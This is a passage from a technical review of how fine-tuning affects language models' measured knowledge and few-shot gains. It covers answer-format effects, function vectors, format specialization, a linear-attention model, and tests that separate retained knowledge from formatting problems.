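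When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B at five times the normal learning rate, its extracted accuracy fell to 35.7%. More replies breaking the letter-only rule can explain little of this further loss, because nearly every reply already broke it at the normal rate. The answers may have been worse, or they may have been harder to extract.

Fine-tuning on other material can have a similar effect. In *SelfAug*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions using retrieved documents. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 71.9% to 45.1%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 74.2% to 72.2%.

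Fine-tuning can also improve the form of a model's answers. A model fine-tuned on the test's format should gain less from examples than its base model does, making *D* negative, while fine-tuning on a conflicting format should make *D* positive. The mixed results on medical calculations and Maltese are therefore consistent with the format explanation, though nobody has checked whether *D* in those tests is negative when the formats match and positive when they conflict.

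*Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) gives some reason to expect that prompt format alone would produce the larger gain. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 1B on single tasks and tested them with three prompt layouts, always with four examples. The models did worst when the layout had only inputs and outputs, and about equally well with the training layout and one that included a written instruction. For early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo, matching the training layout mattered most. Four examples were evidently not always enough to make up for an unfamiliar layout.

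### The same model with two sets of labels

Ren and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on three pretrained models. They first taught each model to answer MMLU questions with a bare letter, using prompts labelled either "Question:" and "Answer:" or "Problem:" and "Result:". They then trained it on GSM8K with either the same pair of labels or the other pair. Before the GSM8K training, the models gave a bare letter at least 99.8% of the time with either pair, and their MMLU accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points between the pairs.

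The table shows the results for GSM8K with the other pair of labels. Each row is one set of weights, tested in two ways on the same MMLU questions.

| Model | Labels used to teach MMLU | Bare-letter replies: MMLU's labels | Bare-letter replies: GSM8K's labels | MMLU accuracy: MMLU's labels | MMLU accuracy: GSM8K's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Question/Answer | 100.0% | 93.1% | 58.9% | 55.7% |
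| Llama 3.2 3B | Question/Answer | 99.5% | 46.5% | 53.8% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Question/Answer | 100.0% | 13.3% | 70.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Problem/Result | 99.0% | 90.1% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Problem/Result | 99.3% | 70.9% | 52.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Problem/Result | 96.1% | 71.7% | 68.9% | 58.7% |

The Qwen3-4B result in the third row is the most striking. An evaluator who used only "Problem:" and "Result:" would have found the model scoring no better than guessing, and might have concluded that training on arithmetic had erased its knowledge of 57 subjects. With "Question:" and "Answer:", the same model scored 70.7%, almost the same as before the GSM8K training. The models did learn the new task; Qwen3-4B's GSM8K accuracy, for example, rose from about 22% to 67% in this run.

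When GSM8K used the same labels as MMLU, no format was protected. After training with "Question:" and "Answer:", the share of bare-letter replies on MMLU fell to 68.6% for Qwen3-4B and 44.8% for Llama 3.2 3B but was still 97.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the damage varies greatly between models. With "Problem:" and "Result:" on both datasets, the three models ended between 82% and 88%. Ren and colleagues report no MMLU accuracy for these matched runs.

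The separation was less clear in chat models, whose earlier training had given them preferences about format. Before training on GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B answered with a bare letter more than 92% of the time with either pair of labels. Afterwards, it did so between 40% and 48% of the time, whichever labels the researchers used for training and testing. Changing the labels therefore does not reliably recover a model's old behaviour.

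Ren and colleagues changed the labels instead of adding worked examples, so their experiment doesn't measure a few-shot gain. But it shows that a prompt can raise or lower measured accuracy by 47 points without supplying any relevant information. If worked examples had the same effect as the familiar labels, Qwen3-4B would have a very large few-shot gain after fine-tuning. Its starting model would gain little, because it already gave a bare letter nearly every time.

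### Reasoning that ends without a valid option

Sometimes a model's reasoning makes sense but its final answer is in the wrong form. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this "superficial forgetting" in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*. They found it in models trained on GSM8K and tested on multiple-choice questions. One model explained why a film review was negative, then finished with "The answer is (6 - 2 - 2) = 2" instead of an option.

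Ordinary fine-tuning may not have caused the damage. While training the model on GSM8K, the researchers also deliberately trained it away from its own answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. They suspect that it learned the most obvious difference between the two tasks, their format. In some samples, the damage also went beyond the last line. When asked a psychology question, the model calculated that a trait's heritability was "100% - 25% = 75%" and gave 75 as its answer.

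The test prompts already contained three worked examples, each ending with a lettered option, and the model still answered with a number. A format problem can therefore lower a few-shot score as well as a zero-shot one. If the examples correct only some of the format errors, the fine-tuned model's few-shot score will still understate its knowledge.

### What a few examples leave out

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found a similar limit in base models. They tested 56, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, on MMLU and GSM8K. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted

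$$A = \alpha\max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon,$$

where *A* is accuracy, *C* the computing power used in pretraining, $c_e$ the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and *r* the accuracy of random guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, $\epsilon$ is random error, and $\theta$ is the average lead of the newer models at equal computing power.

Newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers suspected that the newer models' pretraining had included these kinds of task, so they fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also recreated the lead by giving some of the older models extra training on the tasks. Those models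 scored 8.6 points higher than the other older models on MMLU and 22.3 higher on GSM8K, until all of them received further training.

So much practice could have taught the models facts and mathematics as well as the format. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, provide better evidence about format. Evaluators normally score these tests by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the full answer texts, without listing the options in the prompt. Scored this way, newer models had no clear lead over older ones. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options as MMLU does and asked the models to pick one, the newer models had a large lead. The questions and models were the same, so the newer models were probably better at multiple choice.

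All of these models had worked examples in their prompts, five for MMLU and GSM8K. The newer models still kept their lead until the older ones were also trained on this kind of task. If that lead came only from familiarity with the task's form, five examples were not enough to provide the same familiarity.

A base model's few-shot score can therefore also understate its knowledge. Fine-tuning that includes multiple-choice questions might raise a model's few-shot score relative to its base model's without adding any of the tested facts. If it raised the few-shot score more than the zero-shot score, *D* would increase for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge.

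### Why a format effect can require retained knowledge

Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with the retention reading. Cues such as "So the answer is" and "Question:" don't supply any arithmetic, astronomy or law. When such a cue leads to correct answers that the model could not have guessed, the knowledge or ability must already have been in the weights.

Min and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their experiments with random labels. Since the models did well without correct labels, they must have learned in pretraining what makes a review positive. The examples helped them identify a task they could already do. This result is the classic evidence that examples convey form, and it is also evidence that a model can have an ability despite a poor zero-shot score.

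The strength of the argument depends on how easily a model could guess. Suppose examples raise the share of readable answers on a four-option test from 50% to 85%, and the answers that were already readable stay the same. If the newly readable answers are random guesses, accuracy should rise by about 35 × 0.25, or 8.75 points. If accuracy rises by 28 points instead, 80% of those answers are correct, or about 73% after the usual correction for guessing.

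On a two-label task, guessing alone would account for 17.5 of the 28 points. Open trivia questions, such as those in Chen and colleagues' test, are much harder to answer correctly by guessing.

The two readings therefore differ on whether the zero-shot drop and the size of the gain measure hidden knowledge or mainly reflect how badly the fine-tuned model's answers fitted the test. They don't always differ on whether the knowledge survived.

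The size of the gain is a poor guide to how much knowledge a model has kept, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a base model knows 80% of the answers and always writes them readably, so it scores 80% with or without examples. One fine-tuned version has lost a quarter of this knowledge and knows only 60% of the answers. Its answers are readable 10% of the time without examples and always readable with them, so its score rises from 6% to 60%, and its *D* is 54 points. Another version has lost nothing and always answers readably, so it stays at 80%, and its *D* is zero. Ranking the two versions by their few-shot scores puts them in the right order, while ranking them by *D* reverses it.

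A format effect can also be hard to distinguish from reduced access to knowledge. When the prompt used the labels "Problem:" and "Result:", Qwen3-4B got 23.8% of the MMLU questions right but gave a bare letter only 13.3% of the time, so some of the correct answers must have come from longer replies. If most of its other replies also contained the right answer in a form that the scoring program missed, the low score was entirely a format effect. If the model worked through the questions and chose wrong options, the unfamiliar labels had made it harder for it to use what it knew. Familiar labels would restore the score in both cases.

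## Does fine-tuning change the ability to learn from examples?

Fine-tuning can change how well a model uses worked examples, though people who hold either reading tend to assume that examples help about as much afterward as before. If fine-tuning weakens this ability, the few-shot gain shrinks or turns negative, even when every fact is still in the weights. If fine-tuning strengthens it, as it did by design in Walsh and colleagues' grading model, the gain can grow even if the model recovers no hidden knowledge.

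### Gains that shrink after fine-tuning

At least as much evidence supports the opposite pattern, in which the few-shot gain shrinks after fine-tuning. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than *Graceful Forgetting*, fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of five tasks, with 1,000 training examples per task. One sequence contained only sentiment tasks, such as judging product reviews, another only summarisation tasks, and a third mixed several kinds. The training prompts described the task and gave one input, with no solved examples.

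Jiang and colleagues then tested the models on four other benchmarks, with no examples and with five. The benchmarks covered common sense (HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA), counting objects and following open-ended instructions. The table shows the few-shot gain in points, calculated from their average scores.

| Chat model | Gain before fine-tuning | After sentiment tasks | After summarisation tasks | After mixed tasks |
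|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +4.3 | −10.8 | −1.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.7 | +2.2 | +0.1 | +3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | +13.2 | +8.0 | +5.6 | +6.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | +11.8 | +4.5 | +4.7 | +2.4 |

The gain shrinks in all twelve cases, with *D* ranging from −2.6 to −15.1 points. Each benchmark had only 190 questions, which gives each *D* a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so some of the smaller values could be noise. The cases for one model also share the same starting scores, so they are not independent. Still, the gain also shrinks in all nine further cases with other training sequences.

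The average few-shot score fell in all twelve cases, by 4.7 to 19.6 points, while the average zero-shot score rose in only two. A few-shot gain can also shrink because a model has learned to do well without examples, but that explains little here.

The most extreme result is Llama 2 7B on HellaSwag, where the model picks one of four endings for a short description. After fine-tuning on the sentiment tasks, it scored 47.4% with no examples and 24.2% with five, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A few-shot test alone would not have shown that the model could still do better than chance.

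### Knowledge measured separately

Several of the same researchers had already compared the loss of few-shot performance with a separate measure of knowledge. In *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested each item in two forms. In one, the model only had to complete a statement, such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the other, it had to follow an instruction, such as picking Tokyo from a numbered list. They scored both forms by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so unreadable replies could not affect the result.

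They trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on six tasks in a row, including summarising meetings and completing Python code. Its accuracy on the statements rose by 1.9 points, but its accuracy on the instructions fell by 10.2. They then added examples to recover the lost accuracy, but this lowered it by an average of 14.7 points. A table of final scores in the same paper shows the same pattern with different numbers. The few-shot gain was +1.6 before training and −22.0 after.

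This is direct evidence that a few-shot gain can disappear without a loss of knowledge. But it comes from one model, and much of the test covered common sense and school science rather than isolated facts. The effect also depended heavily on the training data. After two other training sequences, the few-shot gain was −0.5 and −1.3 points, not far below its starting value.

### Function vectors

To explain the shrinking gains, both studies use function vectors. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents the task a model is performing, such as giving the opposite of a word. The researchers find it in three steps:

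1. They run the model on prompts with ten solved examples of the task. They record the average output of each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, which usually makes the model answer wrongly. They then replace one head's output with its average from the first step and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
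3. They take the ten heads with the largest effect and add up their averages.

As an equation, the function vector for task *T* is

$$\theta_T = \sum_{(l,k)\in S} \bar{h}^{\,T}_{lk},$$

where $\bar{h}^{\,T}_{lk}$ is the average output of head *k* in layer *l*, and *S* is the set of ten heads. Adding this vector to a model's internal state can make it perform the task with no examples in the prompt. In one test in the 2024 study, Jiang and colleagues raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 24% to 68% by adding the vector. In another, they lowered it from 52% to zero by removing the vector.

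On this account, a model's few-shot answer depends on two things:

$$P(y \mid \text{examples}, x) = \int P(y \mid \theta, x)\,P(\theta \mid \text{examples}, x)\,d\theta$$

The first factor is how well the model performs the task specified by $\theta$. The second is the probability the model assigns to each possible task, given the examples and the question *x*. If fine-tuning damages the first factor, the model can no longer do the task. If it damages only the second, the model can still do the task, but the prompt triggers the wrong one. The 2025 study concludes that damage to the second factor is the main cause of forgetting.

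Jiang and colleagues tested this by changing the internal states of fine-tuned models. Adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag raised scores by an average of 7.3 points. In one model, subtracting the function vector of the task it had just learned raised its HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1.

They used the same vector for every question, so the individual answers must have come from the fine-tuned model, as with Palit and colleagues' average correction.

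The recovery was incomplete, however, since all four models had originally scored at least 57 on HellaSwag. Jiang and colleagues also tried each change at five layers and reported the best result, which makes the recovery look larger than it would at a layer fixed in advance. The experiments show that fine-tuning left some of the ability intact, but it may have overwritten the rest.

Some abilities also came back during training. As Llama 2 7B learned the summarisation tasks, none of which involved counting, its object-counting score fell to 67% of its original level after the second task, then rose to 122% after the fourth.

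If fine-tuning mainly makes prompts call up the wrong task, it should be possible to prevent this while the model learns. Jiang and colleagues added two penalties to the training objective. One discourages changes in the outputs of the ten heads. The other keeps the model's zero-shot predictions close to those of its earlier version with the task's function vector added. They tested this on six benchmarks after training Llama 2 7B on the sentiment tasks:

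| Llama 2 7B | Zero-shot | Five examples | Few-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 49.9 | 54.4 | +4.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.8 | 27.7 | −18.1 |
| Fine-tuning with the penalties | 49.8 | 53.2 | +3.4 |

Both fine-tuned models learned the sentiment tasks about equally well, with final scores of 83.8 and 85.5. A model can therefore learn these tasks without losing the benefit of examples.

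### A model that answers "True" to trivia questions

*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of a model performing the wrong task. The researchers fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a Google model with 13 billion weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with "True" and "False" as the only possible answers. They then gave the model trivia questions with one solved example in the prompt.

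After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's replies to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its replies to a prompt asking for a German translation were also "True" or "False". Wang and colleagues use the term "format specialization" for this tendency to answer in the training format even when the prompt asks for another.

On TriviaQA, accuracy with one example fell from 17.6% to 0.15% after fine-tuning, and with four examples it was 0.11%. With accuracy this low, the few-shot gain can be at most 0.15 points, however many facts the model has kept. The examples did not override the way of answering it learned in fine-tuning, so this format problem made the gain tiny instead of large.

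Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model learned the format before it learned the task. They made a copy of the training data with the labels randomly shuffled. In the copy, "True" and "False" no longer depended on the sentences, so the model could learn the form of the answers but not how to judge them. They then calculated the gradient for each version, which gives the direction in which training would change the weights, and measured how closely the two agreed:

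$$\cos(g, g_{\text{format}}) = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{format}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{format}}\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. At the first step, the value was close to 1, so training on the correct labels changed the model in nearly the same way as training on random ones. By step 400, when almost every reply to a trivia question was "True" or "False", the value had fallen to about 0.2. The model had learned the format first and was now learning something it could not learn from random labels.

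Wang and colleagues therefore tried to keep the format out of the weights. They first froze the model and trained a soft prompt, a set of adjustable numbers placed before the input. Then they froze the soft prompt and trained the model with it attached. When they removed the soft prompt for other tasks, the model scored 17.6% on TriviaQA with one example, the same as before fine-tuning. It also did slightly better on the true-or-false task than the ordinary fine-tuned model.

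Simply putting a solved example in every training prompt did not have this effect, and TriviaQA accuracy was still only 0.03%.

The soft-prompt result shows that a model can learn the task without losing its trivia answers. The ordinary fine-tuned model has different weights, so the result doesn't show that it still stored those answers.

Such extreme specialization is mainly a risk of narrow training. When Wang and colleagues trained mT5 on the true-or-false task together with French translation, it scored 15.8% on TriviaQA with one example, close to its original level. Developers today usually train chat models on far more than two kinds of task.

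### A model simple enough to solve

Lee and colleagues show mathematically how training for zero-shot performance can make examples harmful. In their simplified setting, the model must predict a number *y* from a list of *d* numbers, *x*. Each task has its own rule $\theta$:

$$y = \theta^\top x + \text{noise}$$

A few-shot prompt contains *n* solved pairs that follow the rule, and then a new *x*. A zero-shot prompt contains only the new *x*.

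The model has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in real language models. Its query and key matrices determine how much each item in the prompt counts, and its value matrix determines what information the model takes from it. After pretraining on many random rules with long prompts, the model predicts approximately

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i^\top C^{-1} x),$$

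where *C* is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each solved answer $y_i$ counts according to how well its $x_i$ matches the new *x*. With enough examples, the prediction approaches the right answer. With none, the model predicts zero, which is its best guess when the rule could be anything.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on one target rule, $\theta_0$, using only zero-shot prompts. When they allowed all the matrices to change, the best solution stored $\theta_0$ in the value matrix and stopped comparing the inputs. Its prediction works out as

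$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n+1}\left[\theta_0^\top x + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\theta_0^\top x_i + \frac{y_i}{w}\right)\right],$$

where *w* can be any positive number. Without examples, this reduces to $\theta_0^\top x$, which is exactly right. With examples, the model averages over everything in the prompt, and the actual question becomes only one item among many.

Suppose the rule is to double the number, *w* is 1, and the question is 3. Without examples, the model correctly answers 6. If the prompt also shows that −1 gives −2, 2 gives 4 and −2 gives −4, the terms in the brackets add up to 2, and the model answers 0.5 instead of 6, even though the examples are correct and it still stores the rule perfectly.

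If only the value matrix can change, the model keeps its ability to compare inputs. It stores the target rule scaled down by a factor of *d* + 4, so its zero-shot answers improve less. The table gives the average squared errors from Lee and colleagues' formulas when *d* is 5, the noise has a variance of 0.1, and the answers without noise have a variance of 1. The opposite rule is $-\theta_0$.

| Training | Target rule, no examples | Target rule, very many examples | Opposite rule, very many examples |
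|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All matrices, zero-shot prompts | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only, zero-shot prompts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix only, zero-shot and few-shot prompts | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In the last row, training also penalises errors on few-shot prompts for the target rule. The stored rule pushes every prediction slightly towards $\theta_0$. On the target rule, this makes predictions too large in magnitude, so the model learns to cancel the error by giving the examples slightly less weight. On the opposite rule, the push and the lower weight both make predictions too small in magnitude, so the errors add up.

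At these settings, even the pretrained model does worse with one to four examples than with none, because so few examples give a poor estimate of the rule. A negative few-shot gain in this model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning has damaged anything.

### The same idea on MMLU

To see whether a real language model behaves similarly, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, already a chat model, on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU with written-out reasoning. They then tested the model with no examples and with seven.

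| Matrices trained | Humanities: zero-shot → 7 examples | Humanities gain | STEM: zero-shot → 7 examples | STEM gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.6% → 70.1% | +6.5 | 70.7% → 71.8% | +1.1 |
| Query, key and value | 69.3% → 66.1% | −3.2 | 68.3% → 66.7% | −1.6 |
| Value only | 70.2% → 67.8% | −2.5 | 65.2% → 71.4% | +6.1 |
| Value only, with few-shot prompts added | 69.6% → 68.4% | −1.3 | 52.3% → 65.3% | +13.0 |

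On humanities, examples helped the base model and hurt all three fine-tuned models. When fine-tuning changed all three matrices, the gain from examples fell by 9.8 points. More than half of that drop, 5.7 points, came from a better zero-shot score on the trained subject, and the other 4.1 points came from a worse few-shot score.

Accuracy with seven examples on humanities questions fell by 2.4 points when Lee and colleagues trained only the value matrix, and by 4.1 points when they trained all three matrices. Their claim that training only the value matrix preserves few-shot performance is therefore true only relative to training all three. Even that difference is too small to be convincing, because the test had 1,000 questions across four subject areas. If the questions were evenly split, each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

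Other results fit the theory less well. Training only the query matrix or only the key matrix should damage the model's use of examples, but accuracy with seven examples fell by just 1.6 and 1.1 points. These two models also learned less from the training, which may be why their accuracy fell less.

Lee and colleagues also tested models on estimating the number of words in each MMLU question. The base model scored near chance without examples, so it probably hadn't learned this task. With seven examples, the model with only its value matrix trained scored 47.8%, and the one with all three matrices trained scored 46.6%. Lee and colleagues call this evidence supportive but not conclusive.

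The STEM results give a reason for caution about positive values of *D*. After training with added few-shot prompts, the model's few-shot gain on STEM was 12 points larger than the base model's, but its accuracy was lower both with and without examples. The larger gain therefore does not by itself show that hidden knowledge came back. On humanities, the same model's few-shot gain was 7.8 points smaller than the base model's (*D* = −7.8).

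The theory covers only part of what happens in a real model. Its examples show the rule needed to answer the question, while a solved trivia question usually shows only the format. The theory also describes a model with only one layer and leaves out unreadable answers. Lee and colleagues present the MMLU experiment as complementary evidence for the broad trends.

### Does ordinary instruction tuning have this effect?

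The models with the clearest losses were trained on a few narrow tasks, so they may not represent ordinary chat models. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 21 datasets, always with examples in the prompt. The base model scored higher in nine pairs and the instruction-tuned model in the other nine.

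They also made models with weaker instruction tuning by mixing the two sets of weights:

$$W_\lambda = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model and $\lambda = 1$ the instruction-tuned one. In every pair, the best few-shot score came at a value of $\lambda$ below 1. In 17 pairs, a mixture beat both original models. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 59.4 as a base model, 58.3 after instruction tuning and 61.9 halfway between.

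Most of the improvements were small, and İrsoy and colleagues picked the best of nine settings on the same benchmark they used to report the result. The mixtures that did best with examples were worse than the fully tuned versions at answering open-ended requests, with win rates against a GPT-4 model that were 0.9 to 16.6 points lower.

İrsoy and colleagues did not test zero-shot performance, so their results don't show how the few-shot gain changed. Weaker tuning may have helped the models use examples, but it may also have led to shorter answers that were easier to score. It could also have restored lost knowledge, since the mixture moves the weights back towards the base model.

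Examples can also lower a capable model's score by showing it an unfamiliar style. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, on GSM8K. It scored 83.8% without examples and 73.0% with eight solved problems from the dataset, even though they asked it to state its final answer separately. With its own correct solutions as the examples, it scored 83.3%. By contrast, eight solved problems from the dataset raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 67.3% to 79.8%. The study has no base-model scores, so it can't show how much fine-tuning contributed to either result.

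The content of the training data may affect how much a model relies on its prompt. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that three instruction datasets contained few requests whose answers depended on earlier text in the conversation. The researchers suspect that this teaches models to give such text less weight. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Qwen3 models that saw more supporting text during fine-tuning used it better at test time but generally did worse when that text was missing or misleading. Both studies concern supporting documents, not worked examples.

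The effect of instruction tuning on a model's ability to learn from worked examples seems to depend on what the examples are for. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish examples that bring out something a model already knows from examples that must override its expectations. For instance, to predict one person's survey answers, a model has to follow that person's earlier replies even when they differ from what people usually say.

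They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks of the second kind, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight general benchmarks, where examples mainly bring out existing abilities, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Trivia questions are closer to the general benchmarks, so if examples don't improve a model's trivia accuracy after broad instruction tuning, a weaker ability to use examples is a less likely explanation than it would be after narrow training like that of Jiang and colleagues.

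## Which tests separate retained knowledge from a format effect?

A fine-tuned model that gains unusually much from examples could be in any of four situations, and several can hold at once:

- Form disturbed: the model still recalls the facts but answers in a form that the scoring program misreads.
- Recall disturbed: the facts are in the weights, but an ordinary prompt no longer brings them out.
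- Knowledge partly lost: some facts are gone, and the examples help the model infer the task or narrow down its guesses.
- Example use changed: fine-tuning made the model better or worse at using examples, whatever happened to the facts.

The table gives the result to expect from each test if only one of these is true.

| Test | Form disturbed | Recall disturbed | Knowledge partly lost | Example use changed |
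|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities, no examples | Close to base model | Below base model, unless the options act as cues | Below base model | Close to base model |
| Examples that show only the form | Most of the gain remains | Little gain | More readable answers, many of them wrong | Gain differs from base model's |
| Examples with wrong answers | Most of the gain remains | Gain may remain, since the subject is still a cue | Gain shrinks if the model was inferring answers from the examples | Gain shrinks most in a model that relies heavily on examples |
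| The model's own prompt template | Zero-shot gap closes | Gap may narrow | Gap remains | Few-shot gap remains |
| Hard-to-guess facts, with examples | Right answers return | Some or all right answers return | Lost facts stay wrong | Depends on the examples |
| Retraining on some facts, testing others | Base level returns | Base level returns | Score stays below base model | Little to recover |
| Learning an invented rule from examples | Same as base model | Same as base model | Same as base model | Better or worse than base model |
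| Comparing question by question | Misread replies contain the right answers | Lost answers return under some prompt | The same questions stay wrong under every prompt | Errors come and go with the examples |

### Choosing the facts

A test of retention has to start with facts that the base model knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers asked the model each question under several few-shot prompts with randomly chosen examples. They classed a fact as highly known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did, and they dropped the rest. They also kept some of the highly known facts out of the fine-tuning data to measure how training affected knowledge it did not repeat.

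*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) combines two checks. The model must give the right answer a higher probability than a wrong alternative, which it could do half the time by chance, and it must answer correctly in at least one of 20 free-form replies.

Testing only the facts a base model recalled correctly can make a fine-tuned model seem to have forgotten some when it hasn't. Suppose the base model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, and researchers keep only the questions it got right once. Its recorded score on those questions is 100%, but an identical copy would get about 80% of them right and seem to have forgotten the rest. Researchers should therefore score the base model again, with fresh prompts, after choosing the questions.

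The facts should also be hard to guess. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* used codes such as GO:0005739, which stands for "mitochondrion" in a database of 39,354 terms. It took 50 random samples of a model's answer for each term and counted the code as latent knowledge if any sample was right. Fifty random guesses at valid codes would have about a 1 in 800 chance of including the right one. On a four-option question, 50 random guesses would almost always include the right letter, so this method would count a model that knew nothing as having latent knowledge.

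Even with codes, failing to find the answer doesn't show that it is absent. If a model gives the right code 2% of the time, 50 samples will miss it in more than a third of cases. At 0.2%, they will miss it about nine times in ten.

The wording of a prompt can also hint at the answer. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* gives the example of asking what position a person held. An earlier study found that "is elected" worked better in the prompt than "has the position of", but the word "elected" rules out positions such as professor. A model that no longer stored the person's position could still use that hint.

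Worked examples can leak information about the answer in the same way. If the answer to every example is a small number, the model may infer that the next answer is small too. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, guarded against this by taking one numerical example from each fifth of the range of answers. When the answers are categories, the examples may reveal what the choices are. Long and colleagues found that the part of the few-shot gain that came from revealing the choices grew with the number of categories. For classifying news topics and question types, it was larger than the other two parts combined.

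### Scoring the options without examples

*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) points out that question-answering benchmarks measure knowledge together with retrieval, decoding and reasoning. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted answers removes the effect of decoding, so the score no longer depends on how the model writes its reply.

Chen and colleagues used this approach to test the same facts in two formats. After medical fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice versions of those questions barely changed. The first token of the correct answer was also the model's top choice about as often as before. If the model always writes its most probable token, many of its failed replies must have started correctly and gone wrong later, for instance by continuing into an explanation.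 This evidence is weaker for answers that start with a common word such as "The".

The contrast was even greater for Qwen2.5-3B, a chat model. Its exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 30.6% to 1.0%, while its accuracy on non-medical MMLU subjects rose from 66.7% to 67.5%. This makes a general loss of knowledge unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model still knew the trivia answers, because the two tests use different questions.

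Option scoring can overestimate retained knowledge because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. A model that has forgotten the year of a treaty may still reject three options from the wrong century. The options may also cue a fact the model could not otherwise recall, which would make a recall problem look like a format problem.

In a multiple-choice test, more options make partial memories less useful. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* used 100 options for each fact, all taken from facts of the same kind, so a random guess would be right 1% of the time. It compared three written prompts per type of fact with its own method, a bare list of solved examples. In free replies, the average scores across four models were 45% for the written prompts and 61% for the lists. With the 100 options, they were 71% and 78%. The lists' advantage therefore fell from 16 points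 to 7 once the form of the answer no longer mattered.

A low option score doesn't prove that the model has lost knowledge either. The Maltese results showed that a model can give every text the same label when the prompt contains no example, yet sort the texts well when it contains one.

### Examples that carry less information

If worked examples only correct the form of the answers, examples with no useful content should help just as much. Researchers can test this with placeholders, such as the "xxx" solutions Cheng and colleagues used, or with real questions on an unrelated subject. Harmon and colleagues recommend that future studies test examples that show only the question-and-answer format, without any content.

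*Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* illustrates the idea with one fact, that the physicist Peter Grünberg was born in 1939. The table shows how Llama 2 7B continued different prompts.

| Prompt ending in Grünberg's name | No examples | Correct examples | Mostly or entirely wrong years | Unknown people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences ("was born in") | "Munich in 1939" | 1939 | 1939 | 1939 |
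| Bare list of names and years | Not tested | 1939 | 2007 | 2022 |

Without examples, the model put the city before Grünberg's birth year, although it had stored the year. Two example sentences made it give the year immediately, even when the years in them were wrong or the people were unknown to the model. In the bare list, the examples also had to show that the question was about birth years. When the years were wrong, the model no longer treated the numbers as birth years and gave the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize.

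This is only one fact and one model, but the researchers saw a similar difference between wrong and unknown examples in a longer list. They gave Mistral 7B the names and birth years of 200 Nobel laureates. Replacing 40 of the laureates with invented people barely affected the probabilities of the correct years for the others, but giving 40 laureates wrong years lowered those probabilities sharply.

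Putting wrong answers in the few-shot examples is a useful test for a format effect only when the prompt itself states the question. This test worked well in Min and colleagues' classification tasks partly because the models already knew what "positive" and "negative" meant. If wrong answers reduce the gain, the model may have been learning the task from the examples, or it may have copied their errors despite knowing the facts.

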